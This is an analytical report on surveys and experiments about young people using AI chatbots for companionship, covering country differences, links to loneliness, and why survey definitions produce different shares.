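The boys' stronger sense of belonging in gaming spaces might mean that young men are more likely to have online-only friends, and so slightly more likely to use AI for companionship. If 42 percent of young men and 32 percent of young women had an online-only friend, and if 42 percent of people with such a friend and 28 percent of people without one used AI for companionship, regardless of sex, then about 33.9 percent of the men and 32.5 percent of the women would use it, a difference of only 1.4 points.

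The Digital Wellness Lab's 2025 questionnaire also included items on social anxiety, taken from the lab's earlier survey on gaming. Social anxiety may lead to both online friendship and AI companionship, because typing to a friend or a chatbot avoids much of what makes a shy person nervous. Until a survey asks about all three together, it is hard to know how much of the 14-point gap reflects online friendship itself and how much reflects the kind of person who makes friends online.

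### Gender, age, money and place of residence

None of the press accounts shows how AI companionship relates to gender, age, household finances or how urban a respondent's area was. Gallup used these factors in its analyses of life ratings and friendship, and it collected enough information to compare companionship use across most demographic groups.

The sample is large enough that a gap of 3 percentage points between young men and young women across the 16 countries would be unlikely to come from chance alone. With about 8,000 of each, the margin of error on the gap would be about 1.5 points if the sample were random, or nearly 2 if weighting raised the variance by half. Within one country of 1,000 respondents, the margin is about 6 points, so most gaps within a single country would be too uncertain to report.

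Age differences are harder to interpret than gender differences because the companionship question seems to ask whether people have ever used AI this way. The youngest respondents were below ChatGPT's minimum age of 13 for well over a year after its release. Older respondents have had more time to try it, so a higher figure for them wouldn't necessarily mean they use AI for company more often today. A question about the past month would make the comparison fairer.

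Surveys of adults cannot fill this gap. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* shows that companionship use is highest among Americans aged 18 to 49, but that group includes both students and people with grown children, so the finding doesn't show whether 16-year-olds differ from 21-year-olds. Guesses about gender call for caution, because the Digital Wellness Lab concluded that differences between boys and girls in online and offline belonging need further research.

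Growing up with more money could make young people either more or less likely to use AI for companionship. A teenager with little money may have fewer clubs, trips and evenings out, and some chatbots are free. A teenager from a richer family is more likely to have a private room, a newer phone and perhaps a paid subscription, which make long conversations easier. These effects could offset each other and leave little difference between the groups. Gallup found a strong link between comfortable finances and how young people rate their lives, but that does not show how finances affect their use of AI.

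Place of residence poses a similar problem. Rural young people may live farther from their friends, while those in cities may use AI more for study and work.

The finding about trusted adults concerns young people with no close friend of any kind, not companionship users. It is the easiest finding to misread because Gault discusses it right after AI and loneliness. Gallup may well have compared companionship use between young people with and without a trusted adult, but the press accounts contain no result. Teenagers with nobody to confide in might turn to a chatbot. But those who find it easy to talk about their worries might confide in teachers, coaches and chatbots alike, which would make companionship use higher among young people with a trusted adult.

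## How do countries differ in AI use and in how companionship users rate it?

About 20 percent of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI daily, according to Gault, compared with about 35 percent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 percent in Brazil. Press coverage gives no national figures for companionship use, and it gives companionship users' ratings for only two countries. In Australia, 45 percent of these users gave the experience a high rating, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

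The daily-use figures and the ratings come from different countries, so they can't show whether people rate AI companionship more highly where they use AI more often.

### Daily AI use

In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, nearly half of young people had used AI only a few times or not at all in the past month. Another 20 percent used it daily, which leaves about a third who used it perhaps once or several times a week. Daily and weekly users together would then make up just over half, close to the 51 percent weekly use that Gallup found in a separate survey of American Gen Z. The low American figure is therefore probably not a quirk of one sample.

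With about 1,000 respondents per country, the margin of error on a gap between two countries is roughly 4 percentage points. The gap of almost 20 points between Brazil and the United States is far too large to be due to chance, but Brazil's lead of about 4 points over Japan and Italy could be.

The low figures in the three mainly English-speaking countries are a little surprising, because chatbots generally work best in English and many of the largest AI companies are American. Less homework during the summer holidays is one possible reason, although British use should then have been higher than Italian use, because Italian schools close in early June and most schools in England stay open until late July. University exams, which many Italian students take in June and July, may have partly offset the lack of homework in Italy.

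Attitudes are a more plausible explanation for low daily use, at least in the United States. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, a Pew Research Center report, McClain (2026) found that young adults were the American age group most likely to expect AI to be negative for society and for them personally. But this finding only compares age groups within the United States. Attitudes would explain the gap with Brazil only if young Brazilians were less worried, and people often use technology they disapprove of.

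Respondents also had to decide what counted as using AI. Someone who reads the AI summary above their search results every day may not count that. If Brazilians were more likely than Britons to count such features, part of the gap would come from how people understood the question.

### Why daily use doesn't reveal companionship use

Half of daily AI users had used AI for companionship, compared with about 26 percent of everyone else if daily users made up 30 percent of respondents. It is tempting to apply those two rates to each country's share of daily users:

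| Country | Daily AI users | Companionship use, if the two rates were the same everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, United Kingdom | 20 percent | 31 percent |
| Japan, Italy | 35 percent | 34 percent |
| Brazil | 39 percent | 35 percent |

Even on this assumption, almost twice as much daily use adds only about 4 or 5 points to companionship use. Small differences in the two rates could easily outweigh that.

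In a country where few people use AI daily, those who do may be enthusiasts who use it for everything. Where daily use is common, much of it may be schoolwork. A country with more daily users could therefore have fewer companionship users, even if daily users were twice as likely as others to use AI for companionship in every country. For example, if 20 percent of young people in the United States used AI daily, and 60 percent of them and 30 percent of the others had used it for companionship, the American total would be 36 percent. If 40 percent of young people in Brazil used AI daily, and the companionship rates were 40 and 20 percent, the Brazilian total would be 28 percent.

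The overall figure of 33 percent doesn't help much in comparing countries either, because the national figures could all be within a few points of 33 or range from 10 to 60.

Gallup could settle the matter by publishing the 16 percentages. The Digital Wellness Lab also has its own data on Brazil and the United States, from *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed teenagers in those two countries and France. The survey covered a different age group, but it could show whether young Brazilians also turn to AI for company more often.

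### How companionship users rated the experience

Medium was the most common rating among companionship users in most countries, but Australia may well be an exception. It had the largest share of high ratings, at 45 percent, so medium could have come first there only if fewer than 10 percent of users chose low.

Poland's figure is harder to interpret. If medium was the most common rating there, more than 44 percent of companionship users chose it, and anywhere from zero to almost 44 percent chose low. So Polish users may have been mostly lukewarm, or a large minority may have disliked the experience.

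It is also slightly unclear whether the 12 percent describes all young Poles or only those who use AI for companionship. Gault wrote of Australians "with AI friends" but of "young people in Poland". If the 12 percent covered all young Poles and a third of them were companionship users, the share of those users giving a high rating would be 36 percent, and the gap with Australia would shrink from 33 points to 9. This reading is unlikely because people who had never used AI for companionship had nothing to rate. Antipov also links the Australian figure to users of AI companions and gives the Polish figure directly after it, without naming a different group.

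How Gallup built the rating is unknown. It may have combined several questions into a score, perhaps on support and closeness as with human friendships, or asked companionship users a single question about quality.

A combined score needs a cutoff for "high", and the choice of cutoff can create or reverse a gap between countries. Take two questions, each answered from 1 to 5, so that the total runs from 2 to 10, and 100 companionship users in each of two imaginary countries:

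- In country A, 40 people answer 5 to both questions and 60 answer 3 to both.
- In country B, 80 people answer 4 to both questions and 20 answer 3 to both.

The average total is 7.6 in both countries. If "high" means 9 or more, 40 percent of users in country A give a high rating and nobody in country B does. If it means 8 or more, the share stays at 40 percent in country A but rises to 80 percent in country B. Real answers would be more spread out and the effect smaller, but it would still be useful to report average scores alongside the percentages.

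### Small numbers of companionship users

Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, but only companionship users rated AI companionship, so the national ratings come from far fewer people. If a third of those surveyed were companionship users, each figure would be based on about 330 answers. Poland's 12 percent would then be about 40 people, and Australia's 45 percent about 149.

The number could be higher or lower because companionship use by country is unknown. The table shows the margin of error on the 33-point gap if 15, 33 or 50 percent of respondents in each country were companionship users.

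| Companionship users in each country | High ratings in Poland | High ratings in Australia | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 18 people | 68 people | ± 9.5 points |
| 330 | 40 people | 149 people | ± 6.4 points |
| 500 | 60 people | 225 people | ± 5.2 points |

Weighting would widen these margins. If it raised the variance by half, the margin in the middle row would be about 8 points. The gap would still be several times larger than chance alone could explain.

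The gap between Poland and Australia is probably exaggerated, though, because they are the countries with the lowest and highest results. If companionship users in all 16 countries had the same 28 percent chance of giving a high rating, samples of 330 per country would still typically put the highest and lowest results about 9 points apart. A second survey would therefore probably find a somewhat smaller gap, even if nothing had changed.

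Small samples matter much more for the countries in the middle. The 6-point difference between a country at 25 percent and one at 31 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a ranking of all 16 countries would be mostly guesswork except for the top and bottom few places.

### Habits of answering

People with the same opinion may choose different answers. Survey researchers have found that respondents in East Asia tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than North Americans, and respondents in Latin America the ends more often. A Japanese student might therefore rate a chatbot's company medium and a Brazilian student might rate it high, even if they enjoyed it equally.

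The share of high ratings was lowest in Poland and highest in Australia, which the best-known differences in answering habits don't predict. If those differences explained most of the variation, Japan would be a likely candidate for the lowest share and Brazil for the highest. Poles may have their own reluctance to give top marks, though, so the result doesn't rule out answering habits as the explanation.

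The share of low ratings would help show whether Australia's many high ratings come from greater satisfaction or from a habit of choosing the ends of a scale. People with that habit also give more low ratings, while more satisfied people give fewer. If Australia had many low ratings too, answering habits would be a more plausible cause.

Ratings of in-person friendships would provide an even better check. If, for example, 45 percent of Australians and 40 percent of Poles rated those friendships highly, Poles would be nearly as willing as Australians to give a high rating, and the 33-point gap for AI would need another explanation. If the figures were 55 and 25 percent, differences in how people answer surveys could explain most of the AI gap. Because this check compares one gap between countries with another, it largely avoids the problem of differing expectations that the researchers warned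 about.

Gallup surveyed both Poland and Australia online, so the survey method can't explain the difference between them. It could affect comparisons with Kenya and South Africa, where Gallup interviewed people face to face. But the method doesn't always change the result. The economist David Blanchflower found low wellbeing among young people in a range of international surveys, whether they answered to an interviewer or online.

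### Language and products

Translation could have affected the ratings by changing who gave them. If the Polish questionnaire used *przyjaciel*, which Poles tend to reserve for very close friends, only people who felt quite attached to a chatbot would have answered yes. Their ratings should then have been higher than those of Australians who answered a looser question, but they were lower.

A strict word for "friend" could still lower the ratings if the rating question itself used it. A Pole who enjoys chatting with AI might rate it poorly as a *przyjaciel*, or close friend. Gallup would need to publish the Polish wording for anyone to tell whether this happened.

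Comparing Australia with other English-speaking countries would also help test the effect of language. Young people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada (except French speakers) presumably answered in much the same words as Australians. If their share of high ratings was close to 45 percent, language would remain a plausible explanation, but if it was closer to 25 percent, something more specific to Australia would have to be involved.

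Ratings are also likely to be higher in a country where only the keenest young people try AI companionship than in one where half of them do. If 20 percent of young Australians and 50 percent of young Poles used AI for companionship, the users who rated it highly would make up 9 percent of all young Australians and 6 percent of all young Poles. The two countries would then differ widely in users' ratings but only slightly in the share of all young people who valued AI as company.

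Ratings could also differ because young people in each country use different products. For example, Australians may have used companion apps more, while Poles may have used general assistants more. Free versions often have shorter memories and stricter limits than paid ones, so ratings might be higher in one country simply because more young people there have subscriptions.

Leading models now write fluent Polish, and their occasional slips in grammatical gender seem too minor to account for much of the 33-point gap. Still, the same chatbot can seem different in another language. Polish past-tense verbs change with the gender of the person they refer to, so a chatbot that asks a girl how she slept has to choose between a masculine and a feminine form. If it uses the masculine, it sounds as if it has forgotten who it is talking to.

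The choice of product is probably the easiest of these explanations to test. Gallup could ask companionship users which service they used most and whether they paid for it, then compare Poles and Australians who used the same one. If the gap nearly disappeared, the products would be the likely cause. But with 330 companionship users per country spread over several services, each comparison might include fewer than 100 people from each country. The test would therefore need a larger sample or several countries grouped together.

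## Are companionship users lonelier, and does AI make them so?

Companionship users in Gallup's survey reported more loneliness than other respondents, but the survey can't show whether AI contributed. Studies that followed people over time, or had them use or give up AI, suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots and that AI may also make people slightly lonelier. The measured effects were small, the results were mixed, and most participants were adults.

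### How large the gap could be

Gault wrote that people who used AI as a friend reported "higher levels of loneliness", and Antipov wrote that they more often reported feeling socially isolated. Neither gave the size of the gap, described the loneliness question or mentioned statistical controls.

The gap could be quite small. With nearly 16,000 respondents, a third of them companionship users, even a gap of 2 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance if the sample were random and about 30 percent of all respondents were markedly lonely.

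Even if the gap were larger, the two groups would still overlap a lot. If 36 percent of companionship users and 27 percent of other respondents were markedly lonely, nearly two-thirds of companionship users would not be markedly lonely, and about 60 percent of the markedly lonely respondents would never have used AI for company.

Without controls, the mix of countries alone could produce a gap in loneliness between companionship users and others. For example, a hypothetical survey might cover 100 people in each of two countries. In the first, 50 percent use AI for companionship and 40 percent are lonely. In the second, 20 percent do and 20 percent are lonely. Even if companionship users are no lonelier than others within each country, 34 percent of them are lonely in the combined sample, compared with 28 percent of the others.

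### Three possible explanations

Gallup's researchers named three possible explanations for the link and, as Gault reported, cautioned that their survey could not decide between them:

- **Loneliness leads to AI.** An 18-year-old moves to a new city for university, knows nobody there and starts chatting with ChatGPT in the evenings.
- **AI leads to loneliness.** A 16-year-old used to message her cousin every day after school. She now tells a chatbot about her day instead, and after a few months the cousin stops writing.
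- **Something else leads to both.** A 17-year-old spends two months at home with an illness. He misses his classmates, and he also has a phone and a great many empty hours. He would have been lonely without the chatbot, and he might have tried the chatbot out of boredom even if he hadn't been lonely.

The first two can also reinforce each other. The student in the new city may skip the first few parties because the chatbot is easy company, then find by November that the other students have formed groups of friends without her.

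Researchers can tell the explanations apart by following people over time or by controlling who uses AI. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone were true.

| Explanation | What changes first | If people start using a chatbot | If people give up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness leads to AI | Loneliness | No lonelier | No less lonely |
| AI leads to loneliness | AI use | Lonelier | Less lonely |
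| Something else leads to both | Neither one consistently | No lonelier | No less lonely |

The comfort a chatbot may provide complicates the first row. If a chatbot relieves some of the loneliness that led someone to use it, giving it up would make that person lonelier.

### Online friends and digital attachment

The survey contains some candidates for the "something else". Gault reports that young people who often communicated online with strangers or online-only friends were more likely to be lonely than those who often communicated with family or in-person friends. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship.

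A shared factor like this can produce only a limited gap in loneliness between companionship users and other respondents. The gap is roughly the difference in how common the factor is in the two groups, multiplied by the difference in loneliness between people with and without it. If the reported 42 percent rate of companionship use applies to young people with an online-only friend, about 47 percent of companionship users and 32 percent of other respondents have such a friend. If loneliness were 10 percentage points more common among people with such a friend, this factor would produce a gap of 15 percent of 10 points, or 1.5 points.

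Digital attachment is another possible explanation, and it has a stronger link to loneliness. According to Век, 42 percent of people with very high attachment had marked loneliness, compared with 20 percent of those with low attachment, and symptoms of anxiety or depression showed a similar gap. If very high attachment were 15 points more common among companionship users, and low attachment 15 points less common, that would make marked loneliness about 3 points more common among them.

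These figures compare the two ends of the scale, so differences between people nearer the middle are probably smaller. Even at the top end, 58 percent did not report marked loneliness.

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* lists the three habits behind the attachment score, none of which is specifically about AI. A teenager who talks to a chatbot in bed until one in the morning would score high on nighttime use, but so would one who watches football clips.

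Distress may also cause some of the attachment. Someone kept awake by anxiety is likely to pick up a phone in bed, which raises their attachment score. Someone whose friends have all moved away may feel lost without a phone because it is how they keep in touch. Similarly, six in ten respondents said they often or always scrolled through online content when lonely, and they found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person.

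Loneliness therefore leads to phone use at least sometimes, according to the respondents. It probably sometimes leads to chatbot use too.

### Following people for a year

In a longitudinal study, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times, which can show which of two things tends to change first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys during the year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

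Suppose two women are equally lonely in April, and only one of them starts talking to chatbots more. If she is the lonelier of the two in August, her AI use rose before her loneliness did. The same method can test the other direction by comparing the August chatbot use of two people who used chatbots equally in April but differed in loneliness.

Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

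The evidence that AI leads to loneliness therefore rests on answers to a single question, which vary more with a person's mood that day than a score from many questions does. But a very stable measure may hardly change in a few months, so it could miss a small effect of AI. The finding that less connected people later turned to chatbots seems firmer, though it also comes from only one of the measures.

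The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers also tracked major life events, such as a breakup or a move, to check that these did not explain the results. This helps rule out the most obvious causes of both loneliness and chatbot use. It is less able to rule out gradual changes, such as a friendship that cools or a depression that makes someone both withdraw from people and type more to a chatbot.

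The Star called the answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely "a pretty clear no", which is too confident for an exploratory study whose two measures gave different results. Hedrih (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that chatbot use may worsen loneliness over time.

Social chatbot use is close to what Gallup asked about, and Gallup surveyed young people in all four of these countries. The main difference is age. A 17-year-old's circle of friends may change much more in a year than a 45-year-old's, because a 17-year-old can leave school, move away and lose touch with classmates. AI could have a larger effect at that age, or the other changes could hide its effect.

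Stanford University researchers analyzed conversations from over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people design characters and chat with them, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). People with small social networks who used such tools to make virtual friends had poor wellbeing. But someone with few friends has reasons to feel bad before opening the app, so the result fits any of the three explanations. These users probably resemble the most committed companionship users in Gallup's survey, but they are a poor guide to the many respondents who may only have chatted with a general assistant a few times when bored.

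### Giving people a chatbot

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people to activities by chance. Each group then starts with roughly the same number of lonely people, so it is much easier to attribute a later difference to the activity itself.

In a preregistered trial at the University of British Columbia, Li, Folk and colleagues assigned participants to daily contact with either a random peer or a highly supportive chatbot, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Petrova (2026) reported in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the daily texts with a peer reduced loneliness over time. Antipov reported that loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who talked to a peer and by 2 percent among those who talked to the chatbot.

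The chatbot group did not become lonelier, which counts against the idea that talking to AI is harmful in itself. What a student loses depends on what the conversation replaces. A student who uses the chatbot instead of texting a peer gives up most of the 9 percent benefit, while one who would otherwise have talked to no one probably loses nothing.

These participants were students, so they were closer in age to Gallup's respondents than the adults in most other studies were. But the researchers assigned them a chatbot, whereas Gallup's companionship users chose to use one. The researchers also supplied a peer to text, which lonely teenagers don't usually have.

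The trial is also a reason to read Gallup's other results cautiously. Gallup found that young people who often communicated online with strangers or online-only friends were lonelier, whereas in the trial, texting a randomly chosen peer made students less lonely. An assigned fellow participant is not quite the same as a stranger on a gaming server, but both results can easily be true. Lonely people may look for strangers to talk to, feel a little better for it, and still be lonelier than people who never needed to look, and the same could be true of those who turn to chatbots.

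Other experiments found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships between people who interacted with a social chatbot and a control group. People with a stronger desire for connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends. An average near zero could therefore hide larger effects on a minority. Such people may be especially common among Gallup's companionship users, because those who want connection and find a chatbot humanlike have more reason to use one for company.

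*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They found no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

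If personal conversations with AI made people much lonelier than practical ones did, this experiment should have shown it, but it could easily have missed a small effect. With about 327 people for each type of conversation, the margin of error on a difference between two types is roughly 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). It would be somewhat smaller after adjusting for each person's starting score. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

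A much larger experiment did point to harm. Researchers in CESifo, a Munich-based economic research network, tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation but also leave them lonelier. If the participants were split into two equal groups, the margin of error would be about 0.04 standard deviations, so the experiment could detect effects too small for most people to notice. Judging how much the finding matters for teenagers therefore requires knowing how much loneliness increased.

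### Giving up AI for two weeks

Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it. In May to July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 others to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

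The table shows how the 14-day group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |

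A drop of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 30 percent of people are above some cutoff for marked loneliness, the drop would lower that share to about 27 percent. On the same assumption, the gap between 42 and 20 percent in Gallup's digital attachment groups is about 0.64 standard deviations, more than six times as large.

The break did not significantly improve participants' emotional state or overall psychological wellbeing. It also did not significantly change how long they worked, so the extra social contact doesn't seem to have replaced time at work.

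The change may have come partly from asking other people for help. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using AI as they normally would. In written answers from the 14-day group, about 42 percent described better social interactions, and about as many described little or no change. Only 8 percent explicitly mentioned going to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. An exploratory analysis linked part of the drop in loneliness to more time spent socializing and, more strongly, to greater satisfaction with it.

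Expectations may have affected the results, because participants knew which group they were in and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel better. The control group's one-day break was meant to reduce this problem, but it can't remove it. Only 14 percent of the 14-day group left before the end, compared with 26 percent of the control group, perhaps because the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying and the others could earn $5.71. The results were similar after adjusting for these departures. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group had used AI at some point during the break, so a complete break would probably have shown a larger effect.

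The participants differed from Gallup's companionship users. They were all adults, recruited through the paid research platform Prolific, and they mostly used AI for practical tasks. A fifth had never used it for social purposes, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of their conversation topics. They had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who depends on a chatbot for company every night might well refuse that offer, or become lonelier after accepting it.

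The experiment is therefore better evidence about everyday uses of AI, such as homework and recipes, than about companionship. Companionship users may be lonelier because many of them also use AI every day for other things, but this can't explain much of a difference in loneliness. If 30 percent of Gallup's respondents were daily AI users, and half of those used it for companionship, daily users would make up about 45 percent of companionship users and 22 percent of everyone else. Multiplying that 23-point difference by the experiment's estimate of 0.10 standard deviations gives a gap in loneliness of about 0.02 standard deviations.

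Loneliness fell further among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but daily time spent with AI made no detectable difference. If the same is true of teenagers, Gallup's question about how often they used AI in the past month would leave out the more important measure, which is how long they have been using it.

### Relief after a chat

Chatbots can make people feel better for a while. Li and colleagues noted that earlier research had found immediate benefits from brief conversations, and Zhao and colleagues cite a paper by De Freitas and colleagues titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026).

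Short-term relief is compatible with the less favorable results from longer studies. Suppose a 17-year-old rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 at 9 p.m., talks to a chatbot for half an hour and then rates it at 4. By the next evening it is back at 6. A researcher who compares her ratings before and after the chat will find a clear improvement, but one who compares them at the start and end of the month will find none. If she used to phone a friend two evenings a week and has stopped, her rating at the end of the month might be 6.5, even though every chat helped.

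Relief from loneliness gives a user a reason to come back to a chatbot, so lonely people could become frequent users even if chatbots never made anyone lonelier.

It is much less certain that AI companionship reduces contact with people. Antipov wrote that specialists had not found convincing evidence that friendship with AI in itself destroys real social ties. Folk and Dunn's broader measure showed no significant loss of connection, and the companion chatbot trial found no significant overall effect on relationships. The clearest sign that AI replaces contact with people comes from Zhao and colleagues' participants, who mostly used it for practical tasks.

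## Do other surveys find the same share?

Several other surveys from 2025 and 2026 produced figures close to one third, but they counted different things. Among American teenagers alone, the share ranges from 12 percent who had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice to 72 percent who had used what the researchers called an AI companion.

### The surveys side by side

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for young people, surveyed teenagers about AI companions in spring 2025 (Robb and Mann, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 2025). That autumn, the Pew Research Center asked teenagers what they used chatbots for (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). The Digital Wellness Lab ran its own survey a few weeks later (Bickham and colleagues). In 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed younger children as well as teenagers (*AI Use by Tweens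 and Teens*, 2026), and the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University surveyed adults.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 30 April to 14 May 2025 | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72 percent |
| McClain and colleagues | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12 percent |
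| McClain and colleagues | Same survey | Same respondents | Ever used chatbots for casual conversation | 16 percent |
| Bickham and colleagues | 13 November to 31 December 2025 | Chatbot users aged 13 to 17: 1,010 in the United States, 928 in Brazil, 1,076 in France | "Often" or "almost always" use chatbots to "socialize (e.g., interact for companionship)" | 30, 34 and 13 percent |
| Common Sense Media | 18 to 26 March 2026 | 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, including 1,032 AI users | Ever used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37 percent of AI users |
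| Imagining the Digital Future Center | 18 to 22 May 2026 | 4,031 American adults who use the internet | Used AI for any of seven personal purposes in the past six months | 27 percent |
| Gallup | 28 May to 21 August 2026 | 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Used AI as company or as a friend | 33 percent |
| Young Life | Published September 2026 | Adolescents and young adults in 11 countries | Have an AI companion | More than a third |

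Young Life's figure comes from press coverage, and its sample size and exact question are unconfirmed. Google sponsored the Digital Wellness Lab's survey and had paid Bickham, the survey's lead researcher, for consulting. Bickham and colleagues disclosed this to participants in the questionnaire. Google makes one of the chatbots in the survey, so it has a more direct interest in these results than Pinterest has in Gallup's AI figures. The lab states that its researchers design and analyze all of its work independently.

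### Different questions to the same people

The Common Sense Media survey of 2025 shows how far a definition can move the result without any change in who answers. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, an article from the California School Boards Association, 21 percent of the teenagers used AI companions a few times a week and 13 percent used them daily. If those two groups don't overlap, about 34 percent used one at least a few times a week. eMarketer's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) adds a figure based on purpose. The same 1,060 teenagers therefore produced five shares:

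- 72 percent had ever used an AI companion.
- 52 percent used one at least a few times a month.
- 34 percent used one at least a few times a week.
- 33 percent used one for social or relational purposes.
- 13 percent used one every day.

The 34 percent and the 33 percent are different groups, though almost equal in size. A boy who jokes with a cartoon character four evenings a week may be only in the 34 percent, while a girl who once asked a companion for comfort may be only in the 33 percent. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), led with the largest figure and called using AI companions "mainstream teen behavior".

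The Elon survey contains a similar comparison. Given a list of purposes, 20 percent of its 1,000 AI companion users said they had used AI when feeling lonely in the past six months, but 38 percent agreed with the statement that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. Similarly, 32 percent said they had used AI to discuss feelings or things on their mind, but 50 percent agreed that they use it to talk through personal problems or feelings. The statements had no six-month limit, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys, which may partly explain these 18-point gaps.

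The center's 27 percent depends heavily on counting people who used AI to amuse or entertain themselves, one of its seven purposes. Two-thirds of the companion users had used AI that way. The next most common purpose, advice on personal matters, applied to only 38 percent of them, so up to 62 percent could have qualified through entertainment alone. Without entertainment, the share of adult internet users would be between 10 and 27 percent, and probably well above 10, since half of the companion users agreed that they talk through problems or feelings with AI. Still, Elon University's announcement describes the emotional or social use of all 27 percent as "significant", which is too strong for anyone who qualified only through entertainment.

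Twenty percent of the companion users, or about 5 percent of adult internet users, reported using AI for companionship when lonely, the purpose closest to Gallup's question.

Two hypothetical 17-year-olds illustrate the effect of these definitions. A boy spends a weekend trading insults with a pirate character on Character.AI and then forgets about it. A girl tells ChatGPT once how nervous she is about an exam.

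| Survey | Would it count him? | Would it count her? |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, any use of a companion | Yes | Only if she sees ChatGPT as a digital friend |
| McClain and colleagues, emotional support or advice | No | Yes |
| Bickham and colleagues, frequent socializing | Probably not | No |
| Common Sense Media, feelings or personal problems | No | Yes |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, any of seven purposes | Yes, if he were 18 | Yes, if she were 18 |
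| Gallup, company or a friend | Only if the pirate felt like company | Probably not |
| Young Life, having a companion | Probably not | Probably not |

### Two surveys of American teenagers

The 2025 Common Sense Media survey and the Pew survey are a good pair to compare because both covered more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 and they took place less than five months apart. Yet 72 percent of respondents in the Common Sense Media survey had used an AI companion, while only 16 percent in the Pew survey had used a chatbot for casual conversation.

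The 72 percent is larger than the 64 percent of teenagers in Pew's survey who used chatbots at all. An AI companion is a kind of chatbot, so the companion figure would have to be smaller if both surveys had measured what their labels suggest. Growth in AI use can't explain the difference, because the Pew survey came later.

Common Sense Media's definition can probably explain the difference. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that the survey counted any "digital friends or characters" that teenagers could text or talk to at any time. A teenager who has talked to a character inside a game or a social media app could say yes without thinking of the character as an AI chatbot.

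Teenagers also had to decide whether ordinary assistants counted under the definition. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) contrasts AI companions with AI assistants and homework tools, while Axios notes that ChatGPT and Claude counted if teenagers used them as companions. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a 15-year-old who asks ChatGPT about chemistry and then complains to it about her teacher has to decide whether she is using it as a companion.

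Much of the gap also arises because the surveys count different reasons for using AI. Common Sense Media's 72 percent covers companion use for any reason, including fun. Pew asked about each reason separately and found that 47 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for fun or entertainment, about three times as many as had used them for casual conversation.

It is therefore fairest to compare Pew's figures with the 33 percent who used AI companions for social or relational purposes. In Pew's survey, 16 percent had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Between 16 and 28 percent had done at least one of these, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Comparing more similar purposes reduces the gap from 56 points to between 5 and 17.

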